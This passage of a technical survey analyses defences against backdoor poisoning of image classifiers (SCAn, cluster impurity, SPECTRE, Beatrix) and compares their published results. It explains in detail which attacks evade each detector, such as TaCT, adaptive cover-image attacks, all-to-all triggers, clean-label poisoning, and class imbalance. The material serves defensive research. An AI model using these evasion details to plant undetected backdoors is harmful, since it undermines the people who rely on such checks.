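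With two classes, the median lies halfway between their scores, so both are equally far from it and $J^{*}$ is 1/1.4826 = 0.67 for both, however badly one is contaminated. Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on a two-class classifier of dogs and fish after adding 70 poisoned images to the dog class. They compared the raw values of $J$ and found that the dogs' was much higher, but this does not show how much two clean classes would differ. With ten classes, $J^{*}$ can work, but the MAD is computed from only ten scores, and if it happens to be small, ordinary classes will look extreme.

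When many classes are contaminated, they raise the median and the MAD, which makes each of them look less unusual. Suppose a dataset has 43 classes of 1,000 images, and each contaminated class has 10% poison at distance 4. If only one class is contaminated, its $J^{*}$ is about 29. If 21 are contaminated, the median is the highest score among the 22 clean classes, and the MAD is the full range of clean scores. $J^{*}$ for each contaminated class then falls to about 5, and SCAn would miss all 21. If 22 are contaminated, the median comes from a contaminated class, and the clean classes become the outliers.

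Tang and colleagues tried this attack on GTSRB with a differently coloured box for each target class. With a clean reference set equal to 1% of the training data, SCAn began to miss some contaminated classes at eight triggers. With an 18% set, it handled 21 target classes. The larger set gave a better estimate of $S_\varepsilon$, which probably reduced the differences between clean classes and made the contaminated ones stand out more. A better estimate cannot help once most classes are contaminated.

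They argue that an attacker who targets more than half of the classes will be noticed anyway. On ILSVRC2012, doing so lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%. The drop in accuracy is a useful warning only if the defender knows what accuracy to expect from clean data.

Guo and colleagues tested a milder case, in which three triggers targeted three of the twelve people in a face dataset. SCAn caught 66.7% of the poisoned images and flagged almost no clean ones, and its average area under the ROC curve was 0.833. It would get both numbers if it identified the poison almost perfectly in two of the target classes and missed it in the third.

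### Choosing the number of groups

SCAn always compares one group with two. A class may need more than two groups if it has several natural subgroups or if attackers have planted several triggers in it. Splitting such a class into only two can put poisoned and clean images in the same group. Other methods estimate the number of groups from the data.

One way is to fit mixture models with one, two, three or more groups and choose among them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

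$$\mathrm{BIC}=m\ln n-2\ln L,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the fitted model and $m$ is its number of parameters. The model with the lowest value wins. Extra groups increase the likelihood, but the first term charges for their parameters.

In the example with 10% poison at distance 2, a second group adds a mean and a proportion, which carry a penalty of $2\ln 1000 = 13.8$. The likelihood ratio of about 76 exceeds this, so the criterion selects two groups. If the defender has to estimate the ordinary variance from the suspect class, a single wider group fits much of the same data, and the advantage of two groups drops to about 23. The trusted estimate of ordinary variation therefore helps here too.

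In 512 dimensions, a second group with its own covariance matrix adds 131,841 parameters, which carry a penalty of about 911,000 for a class of 1,000 images. Sharing one covariance matrix between the groups reduces the penalty to about 3,500, but that is still far more than the improvement in fit that 10% poison at distance 4 could produce. The defender therefore has to reduce the number of dimensions first or restrict the covariance in some other way.

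Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) use Gaussian mixtures and this criterion in a method called cluster impurity. As Guo and colleagues describe it, counting the groups is only the first step, because a clean class can also have several. The defender then blurs the images in each group with an averaging filter and runs them through the network again. If the blur removes the trigger, the network assigns the mislabelled images to their true class, so a group in which many predictions change is suspicious.

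This method does not require the poisoned group to be the smaller one, but its accuracy depends on the trigger. Guo and colleagues found an average area under the ROC curve of 0.964 on MNIST with a 3 × 3 trigger. The average fell to 0.178 with a brightness ramp across the whole image, which blurring leaves almost intact. It was 0.488 for a clean-label attack with the same 3 × 3 trigger, where removing the trigger does not change the prediction because the image's true class is the target class.

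Guo and colleagues first reduce each class's representations to two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then cluster the points with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions without requiring a preset number of clusters or normally distributed data. DBSCAN marks a point as a core point if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a distance of 0.8. Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours. The remaining points are outliers, which the method treats as poisoned.

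DBSCAN can put a small group in its own cluster if the group is dense enough, however many clean images there are. At 2.5% poisoning, an MNIST class contains about 150 poisoned images, far more than the 20 that DBSCAN needs to form a cluster. But a class with fewer than 20 images cannot form any cluster, and the method would flag all of it. These settings are therefore unsuitable for a dataset with classes that small, such as MegaFace.

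Guo and colleagues decide which clusters are poisoned by testing how each one changes the network's predictions. They subtract the average representation of trusted images in the class from the cluster's average, add the difference to the representations of trusted images from all the other classes, and count how many the network now assigns to the class under test. If the class is one person and the cluster contains that person's baby photographs, the difference should mostly reflect age, and adding it to the representations of other people should not make the network identify them as that person. If the cluster's images contain a trigger, the difference should include the trigger's effect and cause the network to assign many of the other people's images to the class.

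The next table compares the methods on MNIST with the 3 × 3 trigger and changed labels. Each number is the average area under the ROC curve for separating poisoned from clean images in the target class.

| Poisoned share of the target class | Activation Clustering | Cluster impurity | SCAn | Guo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.876 | 0.810 | 0.949 |
| 5.0% | 0.628 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
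| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 0.953 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

In the last row, at 55%, SCAn separated the groups almost perfectly but scored poorly because Guo and colleagues counted the smaller group as poisoned, which swapped their labels. When Tang and colleagues apply SCAn to images arriving one at a time, they instead suspect the group that contains fewer trusted clean images. This should still work when most of the class is poisoned.

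The new method was the most accurate of the four on CIFAR-10 and faces. At the chosen thresholds on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.6% of the poisoned images with an image-level false positive rate of 0.2% in the target class, compared with 77.5% and 0.1% for SCAn. On MNIST, its advantage at low poisoning rates came with more false alarms. It flagged about 5% of the clean images in the target class, while SCAn flagged none in most of the tests below 50% poisoning. Guo and colleagues chose the clustering settings that worked best in their experiments, although they used the same settings throughout.

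The cluster test may miss source-specific backdoors. If the representations come from the last hidden layer, the next layer only multiplies and adds. Adding the difference between two averages to the representations therefore changes every image's scores by the same amount, apart from a small correction that keeps the numbers from becoming negative. The test can succeed only if the network assigns the poisoned cluster to the target class by a larger margin than it does the trusted images. A dominant trigger often produces such a margin. But a network trained with cover images has learned to ignore the trigger on other classes, and it may not classify the poisoned images with unusual confidence.

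Guo and colleagues' method did well against a source-specific attack on CIFAR-10. They report poisoning images from one source class but do not mention cover images. In Tang and colleagues' GTSRB experiments, a trigger planted without cover images still worked on more than half of the images from all classes, so Guo and colleagues' result may not carry over to TaCT.

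## How well SCAn detects poisoned classes

Tang and colleagues first tested SCAn against TaCT, their own source-specific attack, on GTSRB (43 classes), ILSVRC2012 (1,001 classes), and MegaFace (647,608 classes, typically with only a few images each). For each dataset, they trained one clean network and four backdoored ones with different triggers. Attack images made up 2% of each poisoned training set and cover images 1%, and the defender had a clean reference set equal to 10% of the data. In every backdoored network, the index $J^{*}$, which compares each class's score with the median class, was orders of magnitude higher for the target class than for the clean classes.

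One of the triggers worked on only 81% to 84% of source-class images, while the other three worked on at least 96%. SCAn also found the weaker trigger's target class, so it can detect a backdoor that is not near-perfect. On GTSRB, Tang and colleagues also varied the size and position of a box trigger. Small boxes in the centre of the image brought the poisoned and clean groups closest together, but SCAn still detected a box of 2 × 2 pixels there. It also detected an ordinary backdoor whose trigger was a cartoon cat laid over the whole image at 20% strength.

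These attacks were large relative to the classes they targeted. On GTSRB, 2% of the training set is about 780 images. An average class has about 910, so the poison would make up nearly half of the target class after poisoning. On ILSVRC2012 and MegaFace, the share would be higher.

### False alarms over many networks

A larger test used the same sets of networks in which the earlier detectors failed. TaCT was used on 1,376 networks trained on GTSRB and 320 trained on CIFAR-10, and source-agnostic backdoors were used on the same number of each. SCAn had 1,000 clean reference images from the test set. The table gives its false positive rate at two detection rates. The first two rows cover classes, and the last two cover single images that SCAn checked as they arrived.

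| Items | TPR | GTSRB, source-agnostic | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 95% | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Classes | 99.5% | 0% | 0.19% | 0% | 0% |
| Arriving images | 95% | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |
| Arriving images | 99.5% | 0.74% | 1.82% | 0.34% | 0.75% |

Each GTSRB network has 42 clean classes, so at a class-level FPR of 0.15%, about 6% of networks would have at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. That rate is low for a detector that catches 95% of the contaminated classes, and far below the rates of the other detectors on TaCT.

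However, finding the FPR at a TPR of 95% requires setting the threshold based on which classes the attacker contaminated. A defender has to choose a threshold without knowing this. Tang and colleagues recommend a cut-off of 7.39 for $J^{*}$ but do not give its error rates in this test, so the table shows how well the scores rank classes, but not how often the recommended cut-off classifies them correctly.

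### Checking images as they arrive

SCAn can also monitor a deployed model. The defender estimates ordinary variation in advance from clean images. Whenever the model assigns a new image to a class, SCAn adds the image's representation to that class, splits the class in two again and recomputes $J^{*}$. It flags the image if $J^{*}$ exceeds the cut-off and the image falls in the group with fewer trusted clean images.

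A single triggered image hardly changes a class, so SCAn can't reliably detect an attack until enough of these images have built up to form a second group. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 attack images before it reliably detects further ones. This is a serious weakness against an attacker who may need the backdoor to work only once, like the crooked administrator in the earlier example, but it matters less when many people use the backdoor repeatedly.

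The test also used far more triggers than most deployed models would receive, with half of its 4,000 images carrying one. If one input in 1,000 carried a trigger instead, the first 50 attack images would arrive over about 50,000 inputs. After that, at the GTSRB rates for TaCT, every 100,000 inputs would produce about 95 correct detections and 320 false alarms.

### How much clean data SCAn needs

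Tang and colleagues gradually reduced the clean reference set and found that SCAn still separated the target class with 0.3% of the dataset. For GTSRB that would be about 118 images, fewer than three per class. After subtracting 43 class averages, 118 images can describe variation in at most 75 of the 512 dimensions, so the program must use some rule to estimate the rest. The method's success suggests that a rough estimate of ordinary variation is enough when the attack is strong. Attack images again made up 2% of the training set, and detecting a weaker attack might require a better estimate.

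They also put poisoned images into the reference set. SCAn kept working until these made up more than 17% of each class. The estimate of ordinary variation, $S_\varepsilon$, gets worse as the share rises, because it begins to include the difference between poisoned and clean images. Suppose a share $\pi$ of every reference class is displaced in the same direction as the attack images. The distance that SCAn measures between the two groups then falls from $D$ to

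$$D'=\frac{D}{\sqrt{1+\pi(1-\pi)D^2}} .$$

$D'$ cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$, however large $D$ is. That limit is about 10 standard deviations when 1% of the reference images are poisoned, but only 2.7 when 17% are. A distance of 2.7 can still give a high score if nearly half of the target class is poisoned, because $J$ depends on the size of both groups. The same distance would be much harder to notice if only 10% of the class were poisoned, so the 17% figure probably does not apply to smaller attacks.

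SCAn needs more clean data when an attacker poisons several classes at once. On GTSRB, 1% clean data was not always enough once there were eight triggers, while 18% was enough for 21 target classes. But 18% is about 7,060 trusted images, and a defender with that many may prefer to train on them directly.

### A month-long search for an evasive trigger

Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker may know about SCAn, so they tried to design a trigger that evades it. Their program started with a random trigger, used it to poison GTSRB with TaCT, trained a network on the poisoned data, ran SCAn and recorded $J^{*}$ for the target class. It then estimated which change to the trigger would lower $J^{*}$, made that change and repeated the process with the new trigger. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors, $J^{*}$ had not fallen meaningfully.

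This is weak evidence that no such trigger exists. A GTSRB image has 3,072 pixel values, and the program could learn how $J^{*}$ depends on them only by training more networks. A month allows about four minutes per round, enough for perhaps one or two trainings. Each network starts from different random weights, so $J^{*}$ is likely to vary between rounds even if the trigger stays the same, and this variation could easily hide a small improvement. The size of the trigger also barely changed during the search. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the program's failure to find a useful direction, in which case the search gives little information about triggers it did not try.

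The program also changed only the trigger's appearance. An attacker can choose how many images to poison, which classes they come from and which ones keep their correct labels. Qi and colleagues tested SCAn against Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, two attacks that leave the correct label on some images that contain a trigger. SCAn caught none of the poisoned images from either attack on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB.

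Tang and colleagues also argue that SCAn is robust because an attacker cannot copy $S_\varepsilon$ from a substitute network. An attacker who knew this matrix could calculate which triggers would evade SCAn, but it differed too much among the 100 GTSRB networks described earlier for a substitute's matrix to be useful.

That difference may matter less than it seems. If two networks compute the same 512 features in a different order, their $S_\varepsilon$ matrices will look quite different, but every Mahalanobis distance, and therefore every $J$, will be the same. An attacker needs only a trigger that gives a low $J$ on both substitute networks and the real one, not the matrix. The experiment did not measure how well $J$ transfers between networks.

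### The 2026 comparison

Yang and colleagues tested SCAn on more kinds of attack in 2026. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 30 clean images per class, and ran each setting ten times. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), the last two with 500 training images per class.

The table gives the share of poisoned images that SCAn caught, or "missed" where it failed to identify the poisoned class. The figure in brackets is the approximate share of the target class that was poisoned, calculated from the published poisoning rates assuming that all relabelled images came from other classes. A dash marks an attack that Yang and colleagues left out because it did not work well enough on that dataset.

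| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (pasted patch) | missed (9%) | 95.6% (83%) | 99.8% (67%) |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 96.4% (9%) | 99.6% (50%) | 96.7% (67%) |
| BPP (coarser colours) | missed (9%) | 98.8% (50%) | 99.8% (67%) |
| FTrojan (change in image frequencies) | 100% (33%) | 99.8% (83%) | 99.96% (91%) |
| SSBA (hidden pattern, different in each image) | 95.9% (33%) | 99.6% (83%) | 97.1% (67%) |
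| WaNet (slight warping) | 90.0% (33%) | 99.8% (50%) | 98.2% (67%) |
| Adap-Blend (overlay, with cover images) | missed (9%) | missed (50%) | missed (38%) |
| TaCT | missed (17%) | missed (33%) | missed (29%) |
| BAAT (clean-label, changed attribute) | missed (10%) | missed (10%) | missed (50%) |
| COMBAT (clean-label, learned trigger) | 97.6% (50%) | – | – |
| LC (clean-label, adversarial perturbation) | missed (10%) | – | – |
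| SIG (clean-label, wave pattern) | missed (10%) | – | – |

SCAn missed the poisoned class in seven of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and in three of the nine on each of the other datasets. It missed TaCT every time, even though it was designed to catch that attack. When SCAn did find the class, it caught at least 90% of the poisoned images, with an image-level FPR of 0.00%. Its results are close to all or nothing, as expected of a detector that must choose the right class before it checks individual images.

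The false positive rate covers only the successful cases, so the table does not count any false alarms where SCAn flagged a clean class in the others. Such false alarms can occur, as in Qi and colleagues' test of TaCT on CIFAR-10, where SCAn missed all of the poison and flagged 1.6% of the clean images, or about 800.

Yang and colleagues propose a rival detector, SCR, which caught at least 98% of the poisoned images in every setting. They gave most detectors, including SCAn, 30 clean images per class. SCR's detection rate levels off at roughly that number, but SCAn might need more. Tang and colleagues had an equal interest in showing that SCAn worked, and they tested it mainly on an attack of their own.

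### Why the results disagree

Qi and colleagues also tested SCAn on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but gave it 2,000 clean images instead of 300. Eight attacks appear in both comparisons. The figures in brackets here are the poisoned share of the whole training set.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | With 2,000 clean images | With 300 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% (0.3%) | missed (1%) |
| Blended | 93.1% (0.3%) | 96.4% (1%) |
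| LC | 100% (0.3%) | missed (1%) |
| SIG | 98.0% (2%) | missed (1%) |
| SSBA | 92.4% (2%) | 95.9% (5%) |
| WaNet | 87.7% (5%) | 90.0% (5%) |
| TaCT | 0% (0.3%) | missed (2%) |
| Adap-Blend | 0% (0.3%) | missed (1%) |

**Clean data.** The results for BadNets and LC are the most useful because Qi and colleagues caught these attacks with less than a third as much poison, using the same architecture and a dataset that also had ten classes. The poisoning rate, architecture and number of classes therefore can't explain the misses, but the smaller reference set could. Three hundred images from ten classes describe variation in at most 290 directions, while the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions. SCAn did better on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where 30 images per class come to 3,000 and 6,000 images.

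This explanation is still conjecture. Tang and colleagues reported success with 0.3% clean data, and 300 images are 0.6% of CIFAR-10. The cut-off may also have contributed, because Qi and colleagues flagged classes with a score above $e$ (about 2.72) instead of the recommended 7.39. With the lower cut-off, SCAn catches more poisoned classes but also raises more false alarms. It flagged 2.4% of images in the unpoisoned version of CIFAR-10 and 2.1% in that of GTSRB. Rerunning the 2026 comparison with 2,000 clean images and both cut-offs would distinguish between the two explanations.

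With ten classes, SCAn estimates the normal spread of scores from only ten values, so one or two unusual clean classes can hide the poisoned one. This may make CIFAR-10 harder than datasets with 100 or 200 classes. But the small number of classes cannot be the main reason for the misses, since SCAn caught at least 87% of the poisoned images in eight of Qi and colleagues' eleven attacks on CIFAR-10.

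More clean data did not help SCAn against TaCT, and experiments on this attack contradict each other. With 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover images on CIFAR-10, SCAn found the target class with no false alarms in Tang and colleagues' experiment but missed it in Yang and colleagues'. With 150 of each, it caught every attack image in Qi and colleagues' *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* but none in their comparison above. On GTSRB, by contrast, it caught none in *Revisiting*, where attack images made up 0.3% of the training set, and all of them in the comparison, where they made up 0.5%.

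The poisoning rate could explain the reversal on GTSRB, where the successful test used about 200 attack images and the failed one about 120, but not the results on CIFAR-10, where SCAn both succeeded and failed at each of the two rates. Qi and colleagues also varied the rate from 0.1% to 10% for TaCT and the two Adap attacks, and reported that SCAn did not match the nearly complete detection of their own method, Confusion Training.

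The architecture is another possible cause, because different networks can arrange the same images differently. Tang and colleagues used a small network that reached 84.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the ResNet-18 that Yang and colleagues trained on clean data reached about 95%. Qi and colleagues found that under Adap-Blend, poisoned and clean images were much easier to separate in ResNet-18 than in a smaller network, a version of ResNet-20. If the same held for TaCT, ResNet-18 should have made SCAn's task easier, so network size alone would not explain the failure. No experiment has changed the architecture while keeping the attack, the clean images and the cut-off the same.

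### Poisoned share and class size

Another possible explanation for the differences between datasets is how much of the target class was poison, which the table of the 2026 results gives in brackets. SCAn found the target class in one of the ten settings where poison made up less than a third of it, and in sixteen of the twenty where poison made up a third or more. At a poisoning rate of 1%, poison makes up about 9% of the target class on CIFAR-10, 50% on CIFAR-100 and 67% on Tiny ImageNet. Most of the attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were therefore much easier to find, which the published poisoning rates don't show.

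A large group of poisoned images does not guarantee detection. The four cases SCAn missed at high shares were two of Adap-Blend, one of TaCT and one of BAAT. SCAn also missed all three attacks at lower shares.

Part of SCAn's success may come from the poisoned class's size rather than the two groups within it. $J$ is a sum over images, so a larger class tends to score higher even when it is clean. An attacker who relabels 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images as one class grows that class from 500 images to 1,500, while nearly all the others stay at about 500. SCAn could flag such a class without separating the poisoned images from the clean ones. The image-level results show that it did separate them in these cases, but the larger size may have helped it identify the right class.

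SCAn caught only one of the six clean-label attacks, COMBAT on CIFAR-10, but sixteen of the twenty-four attacks that change labels. Changing labels makes the target class larger, while clean-label attacks leave its size unchanged, so the increase in size may help SCAn detect poisoning. However, most of the clean-label attacks also poisoned only 10% of the class, which could also explain the low detection rate. Adding 1,000 clean images to one class of Tiny ImageNet and checking whether SCAn flags it would test the effect of class size directly.

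### Attacks on every class, and unequal classes

Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) also compared SCAn with their own detector in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*. With a pasted trigger and a single target class, SCAn and the new detector had the best F1 scores of the four methods. In an all-to-all attack, where the trigger causes images from each class to be classified as another, SCAn failed on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. It also failed when a faint overlay replaced the pasted trigger.

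This failure is predictable because SCAn compares each class's score with the median, and contaminated classes raise that median, as the previous section explained. If every class contains a similar amount of poison, no class scores far above the median, however clearly each one divides into two groups.

Tang and colleagues argue that an attack targeting more than half of the classes would be noticed because it lowers the model's accuracy. Their evidence comes from an attack with a separate trigger for each target class, which meant more than 500 triggers on ILSVRC2012. An all-to-all attack needs only one trigger, so it need not cause the drop in accuracy they measured. A defender concerned about this attack could compare each class with simulated clean classes instead of with the other classes in the dataset.

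Unequal class sizes create a related problem. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made nine of the ten MNIST classes smaller than the remaining one and relabelled images from the small classes as the large class. Activation Clustering caught 61.8% of the poisoned images when the large class was twice the size of the others, 31.5% when it was 100 times the size, and only 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. Lin and colleagues attribute this decline to such detectors relying on statistics of whole classes, which are unreliable for small classes and dominated by the large one.

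They measured this decline in other detectors, so extending it to SCAn is conjecture, though SCAn's formula gives a reason to expect problems with imbalanced classes. In a clean dataset with one class of 5,000 images and nine of 50, the large class would have a $J$ of about 3,180 and the small ones about 32, counting only the direction in which SCAn divides each class. SCAn would probably flag the large class whether or not it contained poison, so flagging it during an attack would not show that SCAn had detected the poison. Imbalance cannot explain the misses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, because the classes in each dataset are the same size before the attack.

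## Whitening and feature correlations

SCAn describes a class by its mean and a covariance matrix that all classes share. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates a mean and covariance for the suspect class alone, using only untrusted images. Beatrix (Ma and colleagues) instead measures which of the network's features are active together in each image.

### A small shift in a narrow direction

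Suppose the clean representations of a class have a variance of 100 along a wide axis and 1 along a narrow one. The class has 950 clean images centred on (0, 0) and 50 poisoned images with the same spread centred on (0, 5). The poisoned images are shifted by five standard deviations along the narrow axis, but this shift is small compared with the width of the class.

Spectral Signatures misses this shift because it scores images only along the first principal component, which is still the wide axis. The shift would have to be about 46, rather than 5, for the narrow axis to become the first principal component.

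Whitening rescales the representations so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. For a representation $h$ and a clean mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the whitened vector is

$$\tilde h=\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu).$$

In the example, this divides the wide coordinate by 10 and leaves the narrow one unchanged. The table is for a defender who removes the 75 images with the highest scores along the first principal component.

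| | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the whole class, wide axis | 100 | 1 |
| Variance of the whole class, narrow axis | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| First principal component | wide axis | narrow axis |
| Poisoned images among the 75 removed | about 4 | about 50 |

Whitening also relaxes the condition under which Tran and colleagues guarantee that Spectral Signatures works. In this example, the distance between the two centres needed for the guarantee falls from about 110 to 11, although the method can succeed at shorter distances, as it does here at 5.

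To detect poison by whitening, the defender needs the covariance of the clean images' representations. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class, including the poisoned images, would give every direction a variance of 1, so no direction would stand out.

### How SPECTRE estimates the clean images

Hayase and colleagues' CIFAR-10 representations have 4,096 entries, and each class has only 5,000 clean images, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix, so SPECTRE keeps only the first $k$ principal components of the class. If $k$ is too small, the direction of the poison may not be among them. If $k$ is too large, SPECTRE includes directions in which the clean images have many extreme values, which cause errors in the next step.

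That step is robust estimation, which aims to recover the mean and covariance of the clean images even though some of the data are poisoned. SPECTRE uses an algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues. It first subtracts images from each other in pairs, so that the differences have mean zero whatever the original mean was. It then computes the covariance and looks for a quadratic function of the coordinates that varies more than it would for normally distributed data with that covariance. If it finds one, it drops the points where the function is most extreme and starts again. When it finds no such function, it uses the covariance to whiten the images and estimates their mean with a similar filter.

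In the example, about 3.1% of the images lie more than three standard deviations from the class mean along the narrow axis, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution.

The algorithm has a proven error bound if the clean data are normally distributed and there are enough images. The required number grows as $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction. With 60 dimensions and 5% poison, this ratio is 1.44 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. A CIFAR-10 class is far smaller, so the evidence for SPECTRE comes from experiments rather than this theorem. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved, in a simplified setting, that a model trained on data filtered by SPECTRE does not learn the backdoor if training stops early.

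### Scoring images and choosing the class

After whitening, SPECTRE could score each image by its squared length, which counts all directions equally, or by its squared projection on the first principal component. Hayase and colleagues use a quantum entropy score that lies between these extremes:

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right).$$

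Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the average of $\tilde h_i\tilde h_i^{\top}$ over all images in the class, including poisoned ones, and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2$ is its largest eigenvalue. The matrix $Q$ gives each direction a weight that grows exponentially with the variation along it. Setting $\alpha=0$ weights all directions equally, and a very large $\alpha$ counts only the first principal component. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, which in the example gives the narrow axis 98% of the weight and the wide axis 2%.

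Each extreme fails on some attacks. With 500 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, the poisoned images varied in many directions, and the first principal component was 36 degrees from the line between the two centres. Scoring along that component missed 118 poisoned images, while $\alpha=4$ missed none. With only 62 poisoned images and three different trigger pixels, the poisoned images varied mostly in one direction. Squared length diluted that signal with variation from the other directions and missed 22 poisoned images, while $\alpha=4$ missed 5.

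To choose $k$, SPECTRE tries many values. For each one, it removes the highest-scoring images, whitens the whole class again with the covariance of the remaining images, and computes the average score. If the removed images were poisoned, they should lie far from the rest and raise this average, so SPECTRE picks the $k$ with the highest average. Across the attacks tested, choosing $k$ this way removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A fixed $k$ of 100 removed 86.8% on average, but only 4% in the worst case.

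SPECTRE chooses the target class by running this procedure on every class and taking the one with the highest average. It identified the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. However, it always picks exactly one class, even if the dataset is clean or an attacker has contaminated several classes.

### What SPECTRE gains when poison is rare

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding mislabelled images to the 5,000 images of deer. The trigger in this table is one coloured pixel. Both detectors removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had added.

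| Poisoned images | Attack success rate without a defence | Poison removed by Spectral Signatures | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 89.4% | 103 | 249 |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 122 |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 59 |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

SPECTRE missed all the poison only when the attack did not work. At 125 poisoned images, the attack success rate after retraining was 0.0% with SPECTRE and 83.4% with Spectral Signatures, which is higher than with no defence. Spectral Signatures had removed only clean images from the class, which raised the share of poison. Chance may also have contributed to the higher success rate, because each figure comes from one training run.

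SPECTRE also outperforms Spectral Signatures on larger attacks. When the trigger was a faint striped pattern over the whole image, Spectral Signatures removed 19 of 500 poisoned images and SPECTRE removed 493. An attacker can also spread the poison over more directions by dividing the poisoned images between two trigger pixels, then using both pixels together on test images. Against this attack, Spectral Signatures removed 172 of 500 poisoned images and SPECTRE removed 495.

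Both whitening and robust estimation contributed to these results. With 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE without whitening removed none of the poisoned images. Whitening with the class's ordinary covariance removed 51, and the full method removed 124.

Hayase and colleagues claim in their abstract that SPECTRE removes backdoors completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but their appendix reports exceptions. When they repeated the test on other pairs of classes, using 125 poisoned images and three trigger pixels, SPECTRE removed at most one poisoned image for three of the nine pairs listed. For dogs and cats, the attack still succeeded 66.8% of the time after retraining. The researchers suspect that the network had already merged the poisoned and clean representations at an earlier layer.

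SPECTRE needs no trusted images, but the defender must supply the poisoned fraction, which controls both the robust estimation and the number of images to remove. Removing too few images leaves poison behind. Once SPECTRE removed at least as many images as the attacker had added, the share of poison it caught changed little, so removing too many mainly discards clean data.

The method also needs a clean majority in the target class. If most of the class is poisoned, robust estimation tends to recover the mean and covariance of the poison, and the clean images become the outliers. This seems to have happened when Yang and colleagues tested SPECTRE on Tiny ImageNet with a pasted patch, where about two thirds of the target class was poisoned. They supplied the target class and the number of poisoned images, but judging from their published rates, SPECTRE flagged nearly all the clean images in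 that class and only about half of the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, where the poison was in the minority, SPECTRE flagged at least 80% of the poisoned images in seven of the eight attacks that change labels.

### Gram matrices of feature maps

Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix for triggers that differ from image to image, which Abbasi and colleagues still listed in 2025 as difficult for many classical tools. Beatrix uses a hidden layer that has not yet discarded the positions of features. Such a layer produces a set of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each position in the image. With $n$ maps of $m$ positions each, the layer's output is an $n\times m$ matrix $v$. Its Gram matrix is

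$$G=vv^{\top},$$

so the entry $G_{ij}$ multiplies maps $i$ and $j$ position by position and adds up the products. A large entry means that the two features are strong in the same places.

In one image, two feature maps with four positions each are both (3, 1, 0, 0). In a second image, one map is (3, 1, 0, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1, 3). Every map has an average of 1, so averaging each map over its positions gives the same representation for both images. But $G_{12}$ is 10 for the first image, where the features occur at the same positions, and 0 for the second, where they do not.

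Beatrix also computes Gram matrices of higher order:

$$G^{p}=\left(v^{p}(v^{p})^{\top}\right)^{1/p},$$

where the program raises each entry of $v$ to the power $p$ and takes the root of each entry of the result. Higher orders give more weight to the positions with the strongest activity. If the products of two maps are 9, 1, 0 and 0 in one image and 5, 5, 0 and 0 in another, both images have an entry of 10 at $p=1$. At $p=4$, the entries are 9.0 and 5.9.

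The program joins the distinct entries of all orders up to $P$ into one vector. A layer with 512 maps and $P=4$ gives 525,312 numbers per image. Ma and colleagues found that the false positive rate levelled off at about four orders, so higher orders mostly added computing time.

### Scoring an image against clean references

Thirty clean images cannot determine the covariance of half a million numbers. Beatrix therefore treats each number separately and relies on the Gram matrices to capture how features vary together. For each entry $j$, it computes the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) over the clean images of the class, then sets limits at ten MADs below and above the median. Calling these limits $a_j$ and $b_j$, the deviation of a value $s_j$ is

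$$\delta_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a_j\le s_j\le b_j,\\ (a_j-s_j)/a_j & \text{if } s_j<a_j,\\ (s_j-b_j)/b_j & \text{if } s_j>b_j.\end{cases}$$

The image's score is the average of $\delta_j$ over all entries. For example, an entry with a median of 10 and a MAD of 0.5 has limits of 5 and 15. Its $\delta_j$ is 0 for a value of 12, 0.2 for a value of 18, and 1 for a value of 0.

To set a threshold, the defender repeatedly holds out some of the clean images, computes the limits from the rest and scores the held-out images. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores should give an image-level false positive rate of about 5%. The defender does not need to know the poisoned fraction, and the suspect class does not need to be mostly clean, because the limits come from trusted images.

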